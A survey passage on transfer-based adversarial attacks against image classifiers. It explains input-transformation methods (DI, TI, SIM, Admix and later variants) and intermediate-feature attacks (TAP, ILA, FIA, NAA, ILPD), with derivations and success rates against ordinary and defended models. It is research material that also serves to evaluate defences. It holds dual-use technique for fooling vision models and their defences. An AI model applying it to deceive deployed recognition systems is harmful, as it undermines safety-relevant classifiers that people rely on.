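On Inception v3, replacing the sign function added 1.6 points to MI-FGSM, 0.6 to VMI-FGSM, 0.4 to PGN and 1.7 to NCS, the strongest existing attack tested. It lengthened a 21-second run of MI-FGSM by only about three seconds. But the gains are small compared with the difference between MI-FGSM and the attacks that sample neighbours. Wang and colleagues likewise found that several later optimisers, including another attack based on Adam, transferred less well than VMI-FGSM.

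Dong and colleagues left open whether steadier attacks transfer better because they find better directions or because they change the image more. In the last column, the attacks that transferred better mostly distorted the images more, even though all had the same budget, so larger changes probably explain part of the improvement. They can't explain all of it, because PGN distorted the images less than RAP and still fooled both models more often.

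## Transforming the image at every step

Variance tuning averages the surrogate's gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. Instead of adding noise, an attacker can resize, shift, darken or bend the copies, and researchers tried all of these between 2018 and 2024. The reasoning again comes from model training, where developers crop, flip and resize images so that a network can't simply memorise exact pixels. A perturbation computed on one view of an image may only work on that view, and computing it on many views makes this less likely.

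Within the usual budget, these attacks maximise the expected loss over a set of transformations, $\mathbb{E}_T\left[J(T(x^{adv}), y)\right]$, and estimate its gradient from $m$ of them:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_{x^{adv}} J(T_i(x^{adv}), y)$$

The average $\bar{g}$ then replaces the single gradient in an ordinary attack, usually MI-FGSM. The target model receives only the original image plus the finished perturbation, not the altered copies, so the attack has to backpropagate through $T$ to the original pixels.

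Suppose one perturbation raises the surrogate's loss by 6 on the original image and by 0 on four transformed copies, while another raises it by 3 on all five images. An attack that uses only the original image would choose the first. An attack on the expected loss, here the average over all five images, would choose the second, which raises that average by 3, compared with 1.2 for the first. The second is also more likely to fool an unseen model, provided that changing the model disturbs a perturbation in much the same way as transforming the image does. This isn't guaranteed, so researchers have to test each transformation experimentally.

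### Random resizing and padding

The first of these attacks was diverse inputs, or DI, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each step, the attack alters the image with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it alone:

$$T(x; p) = \begin{cases} \text{pad}(\text{resize}(x)) & \text{with probability } p \\ x & \text{with probability } 1 - p \end{cases}$$

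The resizing enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width below 330, and the padding places it at a random position on a black square 330 pixels wide. Mostly the same team had earlier used this operation as a defence, because small random changes to an image often stop an adversarial example from working. For the attack, they also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding produced the examples that transferred best.

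With $p = 0.5$, a budget of 15 and Inception v3 as the surrogate, their success rates over 5,000 images were:

| Target model (%) | I-FGSM | DI | MI-FGSM | DI with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 63.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 11.6 | 27.8 | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.9 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 47.9 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

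In every row, DI and momentum together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. This is probably because DI draws only one random version of the image per step and does no averaging itself, while momentum averages over the draws by keeping a running total of their gradients.

Xie and colleagues also re-created part of the NIPS 2017 contest, making their examples on eight models at once. They reported an average success rate of 73.0% across six models, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack. Three of those six were among the eight surrogates. The other three were the contest's best defences, and against them the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%, a gain of 15.7 points compared with 6.6 across all six. The biggest improvement, from 45.7% to 69.8%, came against the defence that resizes and pads its inputs at random. Some of DI's success there must come from using the same transformation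 to make its examples.

### Shifted copies and a shortcut

DI remained weak against adversarially trained models. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) attributed this to differences in the image regions that models use. They mapped the regions that influenced each model's answer and found that ordinary models relied on similar regions, while defended models relied on different ones. An example tied to the surrogate's regions would therefore fail against defended models. Their method, translation invariance (TI), made the perturbation work even when the image shifted by a few pixels.

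Let $T_{ij}$ shift an image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, with each shift at most $k$. TI maximises a weighted sum of losses, $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} J(T_{ij}(x), y)$. With $k = 10$ there are $21 \times 21 = 441$ shifted copies, and computing a gradient for each would be very slow. Dong and colleagues reduced this to a single gradient in three steps:

1. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each copy can be handled separately.
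2. A pixel of the original image sits $i$ and $j$ pixels away in the shifted copy. To get the gradient for the original pixels, compute the gradient on the copy and shift it back:

$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} J(T_{ij}(x), y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla J(T_{ij}(x), y)\right)$$

3. Assume that the gradient on a slightly shifted copy is about the same as on the original, $\nabla J(T_{ij}(x), y) \approx \nabla J(x, y)$. Every term then contains the same gradient, moved by a different amount:

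$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla J(x, y)\right) = W * \nabla J(x, y)$$

The last expression is a convolution, which replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of itself and the entries around it, using the weights in the kernel $W$. The attack therefore blurs the gradient before taking its sign. If three neighbouring pixels in a row have gradients of +0.6, −0.2 and +0.4, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle value becomes $0.15 - 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.15$. The middle pixel now moves the same way as its neighbours, which makes the perturbation visibly smoother.

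Dong and colleagues justified the third step by saying that small shifts barely affect CNNs, and showed that the average loss of four models changed little over shifts of up to 10 pixels. But they measured losses, and the approximation is about gradients. If shifting an image left the loss exactly unchanged, the gradient pattern would move with the image. Shifting each gradient back would then recover the original, so averaging them would produce no blur. The shortcut works only if the pattern stays in place while the image moves, which doesn't follow from translation invariance. It is safer to treat TI as a way to smooth perturbations and to judge it by its results.

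TI worked well against defences. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding TI to MI-FGSM raised the success rate against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 from 9.5% to 25.8%, and against HGD, the denoising network that won the contest's defence track, from 6.9% to 25.7%. Against the ordinary Inception v4, TI with a smaller kernel added only about five points. Kernels that gave distant shifts less weight worked better than a uniform one, and success levelled off once the kernel was 15 pixels wide. Using TI and DI together with four surrogates, Dong and colleagues fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

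### Larger canvases

DI can't enlarge the image much, because the surrogate would then receive an input of an unfamiliar size. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit by shrinking the padded image back to its original size. Its method, resized diverse inputs (RDIM), also drops the probability $p$, so it transforms the image at every step.

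Used alone or with momentum, RDIM did worse as the canvas grew. With TI added, its success rose with canvas size up to a width of around 500 pixels. Zou and colleagues noticed that gradients from resized copies contain rows and columns of zeros, and that a blur damages a striped pattern less than an ordinary picture. They concluded that the stripes protect information that TI would otherwise blur away. Their evidence for this explanation is mostly visual, but the reversal shows that the same transformation can help in one attack and hurt in another.

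Their second method, the diversity ensemble or DEM, combines RDIM on five canvases, from 340 to 500 pixels wide, by averaging the surrogate's logits. From Inception v3 to an adversarially trained Inception v3, the progression was:

- DI with TI: 46.6%
- RDIM with TI: 59.1%
- DEM with TI: 70.1%

Zou and colleagues also replaced the usual small step with one as large as the whole perturbation budget, clipping the image after each step. With four surrogates, this raised DEM's average success rate against six defences from about 90% to 93%.

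### Darker copies

The scale-invariant method, SIM, doesn't resize anything, despite its name. It divides every pixel value by a power of two and averages the gradients over $m$ darkened copies:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x J(x/2^i, y)$$

With the usual $m = 5$, a pixel with a value of 160 becomes 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10 in the five copies. Lin and colleagues, who introduced SIM alongside NI-FGSM, argued that each copy acts as a new surrogate. Attacking several models at once improves transfer, but the attacker has to obtain or train them. If a transformation $T$ leaves the loss roughly unchanged, then $f'(x) = f(T(x))$ behaves like a second model of similar quality and needs no training. They called such a $T$ a loss-preserving transformation and the approach model augmentation.

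To check that darkening an image leaves the loss nearly unchanged, they multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured the average loss of four CNNs. The loss stayed nearly constant for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The fifth copy uses a factor of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the range they tested. They didn't know why the loss was stable, but suggested that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, might cancel the change in brightness.

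Adding SIM to NI-FGSM raised the success rate of examples made on Inception v3 from 52.6% to 76.0% against Inception v4, and from 12.9% to 31.6% against an adversarially trained Inception v3. Lin and colleagues then combined SIM, NI-FGSM, TI and DI on four surrogates and fooled three adversarially trained models 93.5% of the time on average, compared with about 80% for TI and DI with ordinary momentum.

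### Mixing in other images

All of these methods alter one image at a time. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) asked whether other images could help, since an untargeted attack tries to push the image into another class anyway. They first tried mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Mixup lowered the success rate on the surrogate, Inception v3, from 100% to 71.8% and barely raised it on Inception v4, from 43.6% to 44.2%. They suspected that mixup brought in too much of the second image, and that blending the labels added gradients for the wrong class.

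Admix therefore adds only a faint copy of the second image and keeps the original label:

$$\tilde{x} = \gamma \cdot (x + \eta \cdot x')$$

Here $x'$ is a random image from another class, $\eta = 0.2$, and $\gamma$ takes the same five values as in SIM, from 1 down to 1/16. A pixel value of 160 mixed with one of 50 becomes 170 at full brightness and 85 at half. With three added images and five brightness levels, each step averages 15 gradients. Setting $\eta = 0$ turns Admix back into SIM.

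The paper compared four transformations under identical settings, each built into MI-FGSM, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. From Inception v3, the success rates were:

| Target model (%) | No transformation | TI | DI | SIM | Admix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 43.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 82.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.4 | 43.6 | 60.9 | 67.3 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 53.2 | 62.7 | 75.2 |
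| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 13.1 | 24.8 | 19.9 | 32.5 | 39.0 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Gradients per step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

Admix beat SIM on every unseen model with all four surrogates, but it also used three times as many gradients (last row). The table doesn't show how much of Admix's lead would remain if SIM also used 15 copies, varied in some other way.

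### Frequencies, blocks and warps

Later transformations changed the image in more complicated ways. SSA, the spectrum simulation attack of 2022 (some papers call it SSM), works on the frequencies of the image. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness to fine texture. SSA adds Gaussian noise $\xi$, multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random factor from a mask $M$, and converts the result back into pixels:

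$$T(x) = \text{DCT}^{-1}\left(M \odot \text{DCT}(x + \xi)\right)$$

SIA, the structure invariant attack of 2023, cuts the image into blocks and applies an independently chosen random transformation to each. The blocks stay in place, so the overall layout survives while the details vary. With nine blocks and $n$ transformations to choose from, for example, SIA could produce $n^9$ versions of the image, compared with $n$ if it transformed the whole image at once. DeCoWA, from 2024, warps the image elastically, within a limit on the distortion. The warping is meant to imitate differences in which regions models attend to, which also motivated TI.

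The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested all of these using examples made on one ResNet-50 surrogate, with MI-FGSM as the base attack. The average covers 13 models, including the surrogate. DiffPure is a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model.

| Attack (%) | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16, a CNN | Swin, a vision transformer | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 99.9 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
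| TI | 97.8 | 57.9 | 19.0 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| SIM | 100.0 | 70.2 | 43.5 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| DI | 98.7 | 71.0 | 45.3 | 19.9 | 49.6 |
| Admix | 100.0 | 79.9 | 58.2 | 20.7 | 56.6 |
| DEM | 99.9 | 93.1 | 71.4 | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| SSA | 98.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 35.0 | 68.7 |
| SIA | 99.4 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 27.8 | 71.1 |
| DeCoWA | 92.6 | 98.7 | 75.6 | 41.3 | 74.4 |

TI more than doubled success against DiffPure, but against Swin it did worse than no transformation. A smooth perturbation seems to help mainly against defences that clean or blur the image. DI did slightly better than SIM here, but worse than SIM in the Admix paper's results with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The choice of surrogate may explain the difference, because in the same paper DI also did slightly better against ordinary target models when the surrogate was a ResNet-101.

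DEM only resizes and pads images, yet it beat the later Admix by more than 11 points and came within a point of SSA, which is also later. Wang and colleagues observed that several newer attacks failed to outperform DEM, and that some papers had compared their transformations only with gradient-based attacks. They also concluded that local changes work better than global ones, and SIA and DeCoWA, which both make local changes, do lead this table. But the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of locality, because the attacks also differ in strength and in how many copies they average.

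### When a transformation helps

Lin and colleagues proposed that the transformation should preserve the loss. If the surrogate no longer recognises a transformed copy, the gradient on that copy has little to do with the features that the attack needs to disrupt. Mixup's failure and Admix's success with a fainter second image both fit this account.

Keeping the loss about the same isn't enough, though, because a useful transformation must also change the gradient. If $J(T(x), y)$ equalled $J(x, y)$ for every image, the two would be the same function of $x$ and would have the same gradient. All five of SIM's copies would then give identical gradients, and averaging them would achieve nothing. The same objection applied to TI's derivation. A flat curve of average losses is evidence only that the loss stays about the same, not that the gradient changes.

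It also isn't enough for a transformation to be hard to withstand. ATTA, the adversarial transformation transfer attack, trains a small network to find the transformation that most effectively cancels the perturbation, then makes the perturbation withstand it. In the 2026 benchmark it averaged 40.2%, less than two points above plain MI-FGSM.

Stronger transformations also lower the success rate on the surrogate. When Xie and colleagues raised DI's probability $p$ from 0 to 1, success on unseen models rose and success on the surrogates fell. They attacked six surrogates at once, which is harder than attacking one. In one of these tests, at $p = 0.5$, momentum with DI fooled the surrogates 92.8% of the time and an unseen adversarially trained Inception v3 44.6% of the time. Without DI, the figures were 96.8% and 22.8%.

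Most of the gain came at small values of $p$, where success on the surrogates fell only slightly. At $p = 1$, the attack never computes a gradient on the image it will submit, and Xie and colleagues recommended that setting only when the target model probably differs from any known network. DeCoWA is a more extreme example of this tradeoff between transfer and success on the surrogate. It fooled VGG-16 more often than its own surrogate, whereas I-FGSM succeeded almost every time on its surrogate but rarely elsewhere. An attacker who cares only about the target model should be willing to accept less success on the surrogate.

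### When resizing hurts

By 2026, DI was a near-default component of transfer attacks, on the assumption that more diversity is better. In June of that year, Jiang and Chen (2026) reported in *The Scissors Effect* that this assumption is often wrong for one class of surrogates. They varied $p$ on ordinary surrogates and on robust (adversarially trained) ones, keeping the rest of the attack fixed. As $p$ increased, the success rates from the two kinds of surrogate moved in opposite directions.

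Their ImageNet experiment used MI-FGSM with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps on 1,000 images, and they repeated the DI runs with five random seeds. DI here means transforming the image at every step ($p = 1$). Both surrogates in the table are ResNet-50s, and neither was among the target models.

| Target model (%) | Ordinary surrogate, no DI | Ordinary surrogate, DI | Robust surrogate, no DI | Robust surrogate, DI |
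|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

DI raised the success rate of attacks made on the ordinary surrogate by 14.6 points and lowered that of attacks made on the robust one by 10.3. The robust surrogate still did better with DI, but by a smaller margin. Its success rate fell against all four target models, but the drop ranged from about 5 to 16 points, and Jiang and Chen claim only that the direction is consistent. Success changed steadily with $p$ on ImageNet, so the usual setting of 0.5 would presumably cause a smaller drop.

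They suggest that DI pushes the gradient away from its true direction, because the surrogate receives a distorted image, but also averages out noise. In a made-up example, an ordinary surrogate's gradient has a noise variance of 9, which DI cuts to 4 while adding a squared bias of 2, so the total error falls from 9 to 6. A robust surrogate's gradient is much less noisy, so DI might cut its variance only from 1 to 0.8 while adding the same squared bias, and the error would rise from 1 to 2.8. Their measurements fit this pattern, and resizing did about four times as much as shifting. They still call it a candidate explanation, because the simplified model behind it doesn't describe DI's gradients accurately.

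The finding has other limits. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, two robust surrogates lost 8.4 and 7.1 points, while the ordinary one gained 3.9 points at $p = 0.4$ and almost nothing at $p = 1$. On CIFAR-100, which Jiang and Chen had registered in advance as a test of the effect's scope, no change exceeded 1.5 points, and the robust and ordinary surrogates no longer moved in opposite directions. Their version of DI also shrinks the image before padding it, whereas the original enlarges it, so some of the damage may come from lost detail.

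The clearest practical consequence is that people who test a defence by attacking from a robust surrogate with DI switched on will overestimate the defence, because the attack is weaker than it could be. Jiang and Chen propose deciding whether to use DI by measuring how much the surrogate's gradient changes when the input changes slightly. This measurement correctly predicted whether DI would help or hurt on seven new ImageNet surrogates, but on only three of seven on CIFAR-100, and they found no measured advantage over checking how the surrogate was trained.

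## Attacking internal features instead of the final answer

The attacks described so far all raise the loss on the surrogate's final answer. From 2018, several groups instead attacked the internal features the surrogate computes before it reaches that answer.

A CNN processes an image in layers. Each layer runs a set of small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. These numbers are the layer's features. Filters in the first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in the last layers to something closer to whole objects, a progression that *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) called a feature hierarchy. To attack one layer, researchers split the surrogate in two at that layer:

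$$f_s(x) = g(h(x))$$

Here $h$ turns the image into features, and $g$ turns the features into class scores.

### The argument from shared features

The usual case for attacking features goes like this:

1. Networks trained on the same task learn similar features in their middle layers.
2. Their later layers, which turn those features into an answer, differ more.
3. A perturbation that damages the surrogate's mid-level features will therefore damage the target model's too.
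4. With its features damaged, the target model gives a wrong answer.

The papers mostly assume that mid-level features are similar across models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, wrote that different networks share the most critical features, citing earlier work. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, said only that models might share them. In one test they gave the surrogate and target models identical early layers to simplify the analysis, so it can't show whether separately trained models have similar early layers.

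They have better evidence that differences in the later layers reduce transfer. Using ten pairs of VGG-19 networks (an older CNN design), they ran I-FGSM on one network of each pair but replaced part of its gradient with the other network's. Taking either the pattern of active units in the later layers or the gradient at the logits from the other network made the examples transfer much better. They didn't try the same swap in the early layers, so the experiment doesn't show that the later layers differ more than the early ones.

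Some evidence suggests that overfitting to the surrogate does not arise mainly in its later layers. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, relied on an earlier finding that the decision boundaries of different CNNs often align. They also compared ordinary I-FGSM perturbations with perturbations that fooled four models at once. Both kinds shifted the surrogate's features, and the directions of these shifts became more similar from one layer to the next. If overfitting arose mainly in the later layers, those directions should have diverged there.

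Researchers have tested more directly whether damage to one model's features carries over to another's. In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018) made examples on Inception v3 and recorded the features in the second-to-last layer of Inception v4. In a three-dimensional projection of those features, their examples were much further from the clean images than FGSM or I-FGSM examples were. But that layer is so close to the final answer that a large shift there is nearly the same as a successful attack. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) provides more relevant evidence. Its analysis suggested that perturbations that strongly affect mid-level features in one architecture also affect them in another, even when the data and task differ.

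*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) noted that larger disturbances in the middle layers generally go with better transfer. But size can't be the only factor, because some features count against the correct label, and removing them helps the target model answer correctly.

### Moving features away from the original

Zhou and colleagues' attack, TAP, adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

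$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ J(x+\delta, y) + \lambda \sum_{d} \left\|T(h_d(x)) - T(h_d(x+\delta))\right\|_2 + \eta \sum_i |R_i(\delta)|$$

The middle term measures how far the features move in each layer $d$. $T$ takes the square root of each feature's size and keeps its sign, so that a few large features don't dominate. In the last term, $R_i(\delta)$ is the average of the perturbation over a small square of pixels. Neighbouring changes of +16 and −16 cancel, while two changes of +16 do not, so the term favours smooth perturbations, much as TI's blur does.

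With Inception v3 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and five steps, TAP fooled Inception v4 77.9% of the time, compared with 32.3% for I-FGSM and 52.7% for MI-FGSM. The paper reports the target model's accuracy under attack, and the rates given here are 100 minus that accuracy. The feature term produced most of the gain on ordinary models, and the smoothing term helped against adversarially trained ones. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, TAP beat I-FGSM by 8.1 to 18.5 percentage points against four adversarially trained models but gained almost nothing on ordinary ones, and it did slightly worse on Inception v4 (71.9% against 75.5%).

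Zhou and colleagues argued mainly from fading gradients rather than shared features. They thought that gradients shrink as they pass back through a deep network, and that a loss on intermediate layers gives the attack a stronger signal. VGG-16 has few layers and large gradients, so the lack of a gain on ordinary models fits this account. But I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients alone shouldn't weaken the attack.

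### Enlarging an existing shift

The intermediate level attack (ILA), from Huang and colleagues, starts from an adversarial example $x'$ made by another attack. They reasoned that its direction is probably not the best for transfer but is a reasonable guide, since the example transfers far better than random noise. The pixel budget limits the size of the perturbation but doesn't directly limit the change in features, so a different perturbation within the same budget may move the features further.

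ILA records the guide's feature shift, returns to the clean image, and looks for a new example $x''$ that minimises

$$L_{ILA} = -\left(h(x'') - h(x)\right) \cdot \left(h(x') - h(x)\right)$$

The dot product grows when the new shift is longer or better aligned with the guide's shift. If the guide's shift is (3, 1), repeating it gives a dot product of 10. A shift of (6, −1) gives 17, so it scores higher under ILA even though its direction is somewhat different.

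On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of MI-FGSM with ten steps of MI-FGSM followed by ten of ILA. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ILA raised the success rate on three other CNNs by 3.2 to 7.4 percentage points. The gain was much larger on ImageNet with Inception v3 as the surrogate and DI's examples as guides. Success rose from 49.8% to 73.3% on Inception v4 and from 45.4% to 70.7% on Inception-ResNet v2. With TAP's examples as guides, success rose by only four or five points.

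### Weighting the features

TAP disturbs all features without regard to their importance. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argued that a classifier also picks up faint patterns with no obvious connection to the object, and that disturbing these makes the attack overfit the surrogate. They assumed that such patterns are specific to each model, but the "non-robust features" theory of transfer holds that models share many of them.

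Their method, FIA, gives each feature a weight. It makes $N = 30$ copies of the clean image, sets a random 30% of the pixels in each to zero, and averages the gradients of the true label's logit, $\ell_y$:

$$w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, \ell_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial\, h(x \odot M_n)}, \qquad L_{FIA}(x^{adv}) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x^{adv})$$

$M_n$ is the mask for copy $n$, and $C$ rescales the weights without changing their proportions. The attack uses MI-FGSM to minimise $L_{FIA}$, which lowers features that support the true label and raises those that count against it. It computes the weights only once, so a ten-step attack needs about 40 gradients.

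Here is an invented case with three features and three masked copies, leaving out $C$:

| Feature | Value on the clean image | Gradients on the masked copies | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | +0.8 |
| B | 1 | −0.4, −0.6, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.9, −0.8, 0.2 | +0.1 |

The loss on the clean image is $4(0.8) + 1(-0.5) + 3(0.1) = 3.0$. Suppose one perturbation sets feature C to zero, leaving values of (4, 1, 0), and another changes the values to (2, 2, 3). The first moves the features by a distance of 3 and the second by about 2.2, so an attack that only maximises distance would choose the first. But FIA would choose the second, because it lowers the loss to $1.6 - 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.9$, while the first lowers it only to 2.7. Averaging gradients over the masked copies also matters, because feature C looks as important as feature A on the first copy alone, but its gradient changes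 sign between copies and mostly cancels out.

Zhang and colleagues found a weakness in these weights. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Suppose the class score rises by one point for each unit of a feature until the feature reaches 2, then stays flat. At a value of 5 the gradient is zero, even though the feature has added two points to the score. Averaging the gradient as the feature rises steadily from 0 to 5 corrects this. The gradient is 1 for the first 40% of the way and zero after that, so its average is 0.4. Multiplying by the total change gives $0.4 \times 5 = 2$, the correct contribution.

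Their attack, NAA, does this along a straight line from a black image $x'$ to the original. Computing each feature's exact contribution would take nearly a million gradient operations per point on the line, so they assumed that the gradients of the earlier and later parts of the network are uncorrelated along it. The contribution, or attribution, of feature $j$ then becomes

$$A_j \approx \left(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\right) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial h_j}(x_m)$$

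where $x_m$ are $n = 30$ points on the line and $f_s$ stands for the score of the true class. The assumption is doubtful, because both gradients come from the same images, but it reduces the cost to one gradient per point.

During the attack, the adversarial example's features replace $h_j(x)$, and NAA minimises the sum of the attributions. At the settings Zhang and colleagues used, this is almost the same attack as FIA. The black image's features are constants, so subtracting them doesn't affect the gradient, which leaves a weighted sum of features, as in FIA. FIA computes its weights from masked copies of the image, while NAA uses darkened copies similar to those in SIM.

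Zhang and colleagues compared the feature losses using Inception v3 as the surrogate, a maximum perturbation of 16 and ten steps. NRDM maximises the unweighted distance between features. FDA lowers features above the average activation and raises those below it.

| Target model (%) | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 41.1 | 61.3 | 42.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 39.9 | 53.9 | 36.0 | 79.1 | 82.4 |
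| ResNet-152 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 71.6 | 77.1 |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 (three-model version) | 16.0 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 36.1 | 50.5 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 (three-model version) | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 20.0 | 31.5 |

NRDM and FDA did worse than MI-FGSM against the adversarially trained models, so damaging the surrogate's features isn't enough to make an example transfer. The FIA paper tests the weights more directly by comparing an unweighted loss, one weighted by the gradient on the clean image, and FIA's own, which is weighted by the gradient averaged over masked copies of the image. FIA's loss did best by a wide margin, so the averaging accounts for much of the improvement.

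NAA's lead over FIA is small on ordinary models and large on adversarially trained ones, but FIA may have been at a disadvantage on the latter. The FIA paper masks only 10% of pixels when attacking defended models and reports 43.9% and 23.5% for the last two rows. The choice of surrogate also matters a lot. With VGG-16 as the surrogate instead of Inception v3, FIA fooled every ordinary target model more than 92% of the time, though even MI-FGSM fooled each at least 74% of the time.

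Later attacks often kept FIA's loss and changed its weights. For example, RPA computes the weights by masking patches of different sizes, and FMAA updates them with momentum. Both beat FIA in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich and colleagues, 2020) adapted feature attacks for targeted use by modelling the features typical of each class.

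### Shrinking the shift during the attack

Li and colleagues criticised ILA for letting the features stray from the guide's direction. In their test with identical early layers, ILA's shift had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the guide, where 1 means the same direction. Shifts exactly along the guide raised the target model's loss more, even though they were smaller.

Their alternative, ILPD (intermediate-level perturbation decay), needs no guide. It solves

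$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ J_g\left(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\left(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\right),\ y\right)$$

where $J_g$ is the loss after the later layers $g$ have processed the features. If a feature falls from 4 to 1 and $\gamma = 10$, $g$ receives 3.7 instead of 1. The attack therefore has to find a shift so harmful that even a tenth of it raises the loss. The finished example isn't decayed, so the target model receives the full perturbation.

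Li and colleagues also explained this in terms of gradients. As I-FGSM proceeds, the surrogate's predictions become more wrong than the target model's, and the two models' gradients diverge. Decay keeps the surrogate's predictions closer to the target's. On their VGG-19 pairs, ILPD's gradients matched the target's better than I-FGSM's did, especially after the first 20 steps, and ILPD finished four points ahead.

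The main test used examples made on a ResNet-50 from 5,000 ImageNet images, in 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8. The average covers 13 target models, including a different ResNet-50.

| Attack | VGG-19 (%) | ViT-B (%) | Swin-B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 45.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| DI | 83.5 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 46.9 |
| NAA | 83.0 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 46.4 |
| ILA++, a successor to ILA | 78.5 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 47.0 |
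| ILPD | 88.1 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 57.1 |

Some of ILPD's lead over I-FGSM may come from random noise, which Li and colleagues added to the clean images at each step because NAA and ILA++ also use random changes. DI, which doesn't target internal features, did about as well as NAA and ILA++. All of these attacks remained weak against vision transformers such as ViT-B and Swin-B, perhaps because a CNN's mid-level features resemble another CNN's more than a transformer's.

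### Choosing the layer

An attacker who targets a single layer has to choose which one. They can't choose by measuring success on the surrogate, because the layer that works best there is usually too deep for the examples to transfer well. When Zhang and colleagues tested NAA with Inception v3 as the surrogate, targeting deep layers worked best on Inception v3 itself, while targeting middle layers worked best on other models.

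| Attack | Surrogate | Layer attacked | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Inception v3 | All layers | No choice needed, though on ResNets it used only selected blocks |
| ILA | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Third of four stages | A rule that uses only the surrogate |
| FIA | ResNet-152 | End of the second of four stages | Tried a few middle layers and kept the one with the best results |
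| NAA | ResNet-152 | End of the second stage | Chose a middle layer |
| ILPD | ResNet-50 | End of the second stage | Gave no rule, but tested other positions |

Wang, Guo and colleagues argued that early layers haven't learned anything about the classes and that late ones are specific to the model. Huang and colleagues instead attributed ILA's weaker performance in the last layers to those layers' linearity. ILA in effect replaces the decision boundary with a flat one. In the last layers, the surrogate's boundary is flat, but the boundary that models share is not. When Huang and colleagues added three layers near the end of a ResNet-18, ILA's performance fell off less if those layers were non-linear, which supports their explanation.

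Of these groups, only Huang and colleagues give a rule for choosing a layer without the target model. The attacker runs ILA once on each layer of the surrogate and, for each run, measures at every layer how much further the features moved than they did with the guide. Some of the resulting curves peak at the layer under attack, and the rule picks the latest layer for which this happens. It found the best layer for three of four CIFAR-10 surrogates. For GoogLeNet, its choice was at most 1.3 points worse than the best layer when MI-FGSM supplied the guide, but up to 7.3 points worse with another attack. The group developed the rule by observing these same networks, though, so its success on them isn't an independent test. In the ImageNet comparison with DI, the paper labels ILA's results "Opt", its term for a layer chosen by testing on the target models.

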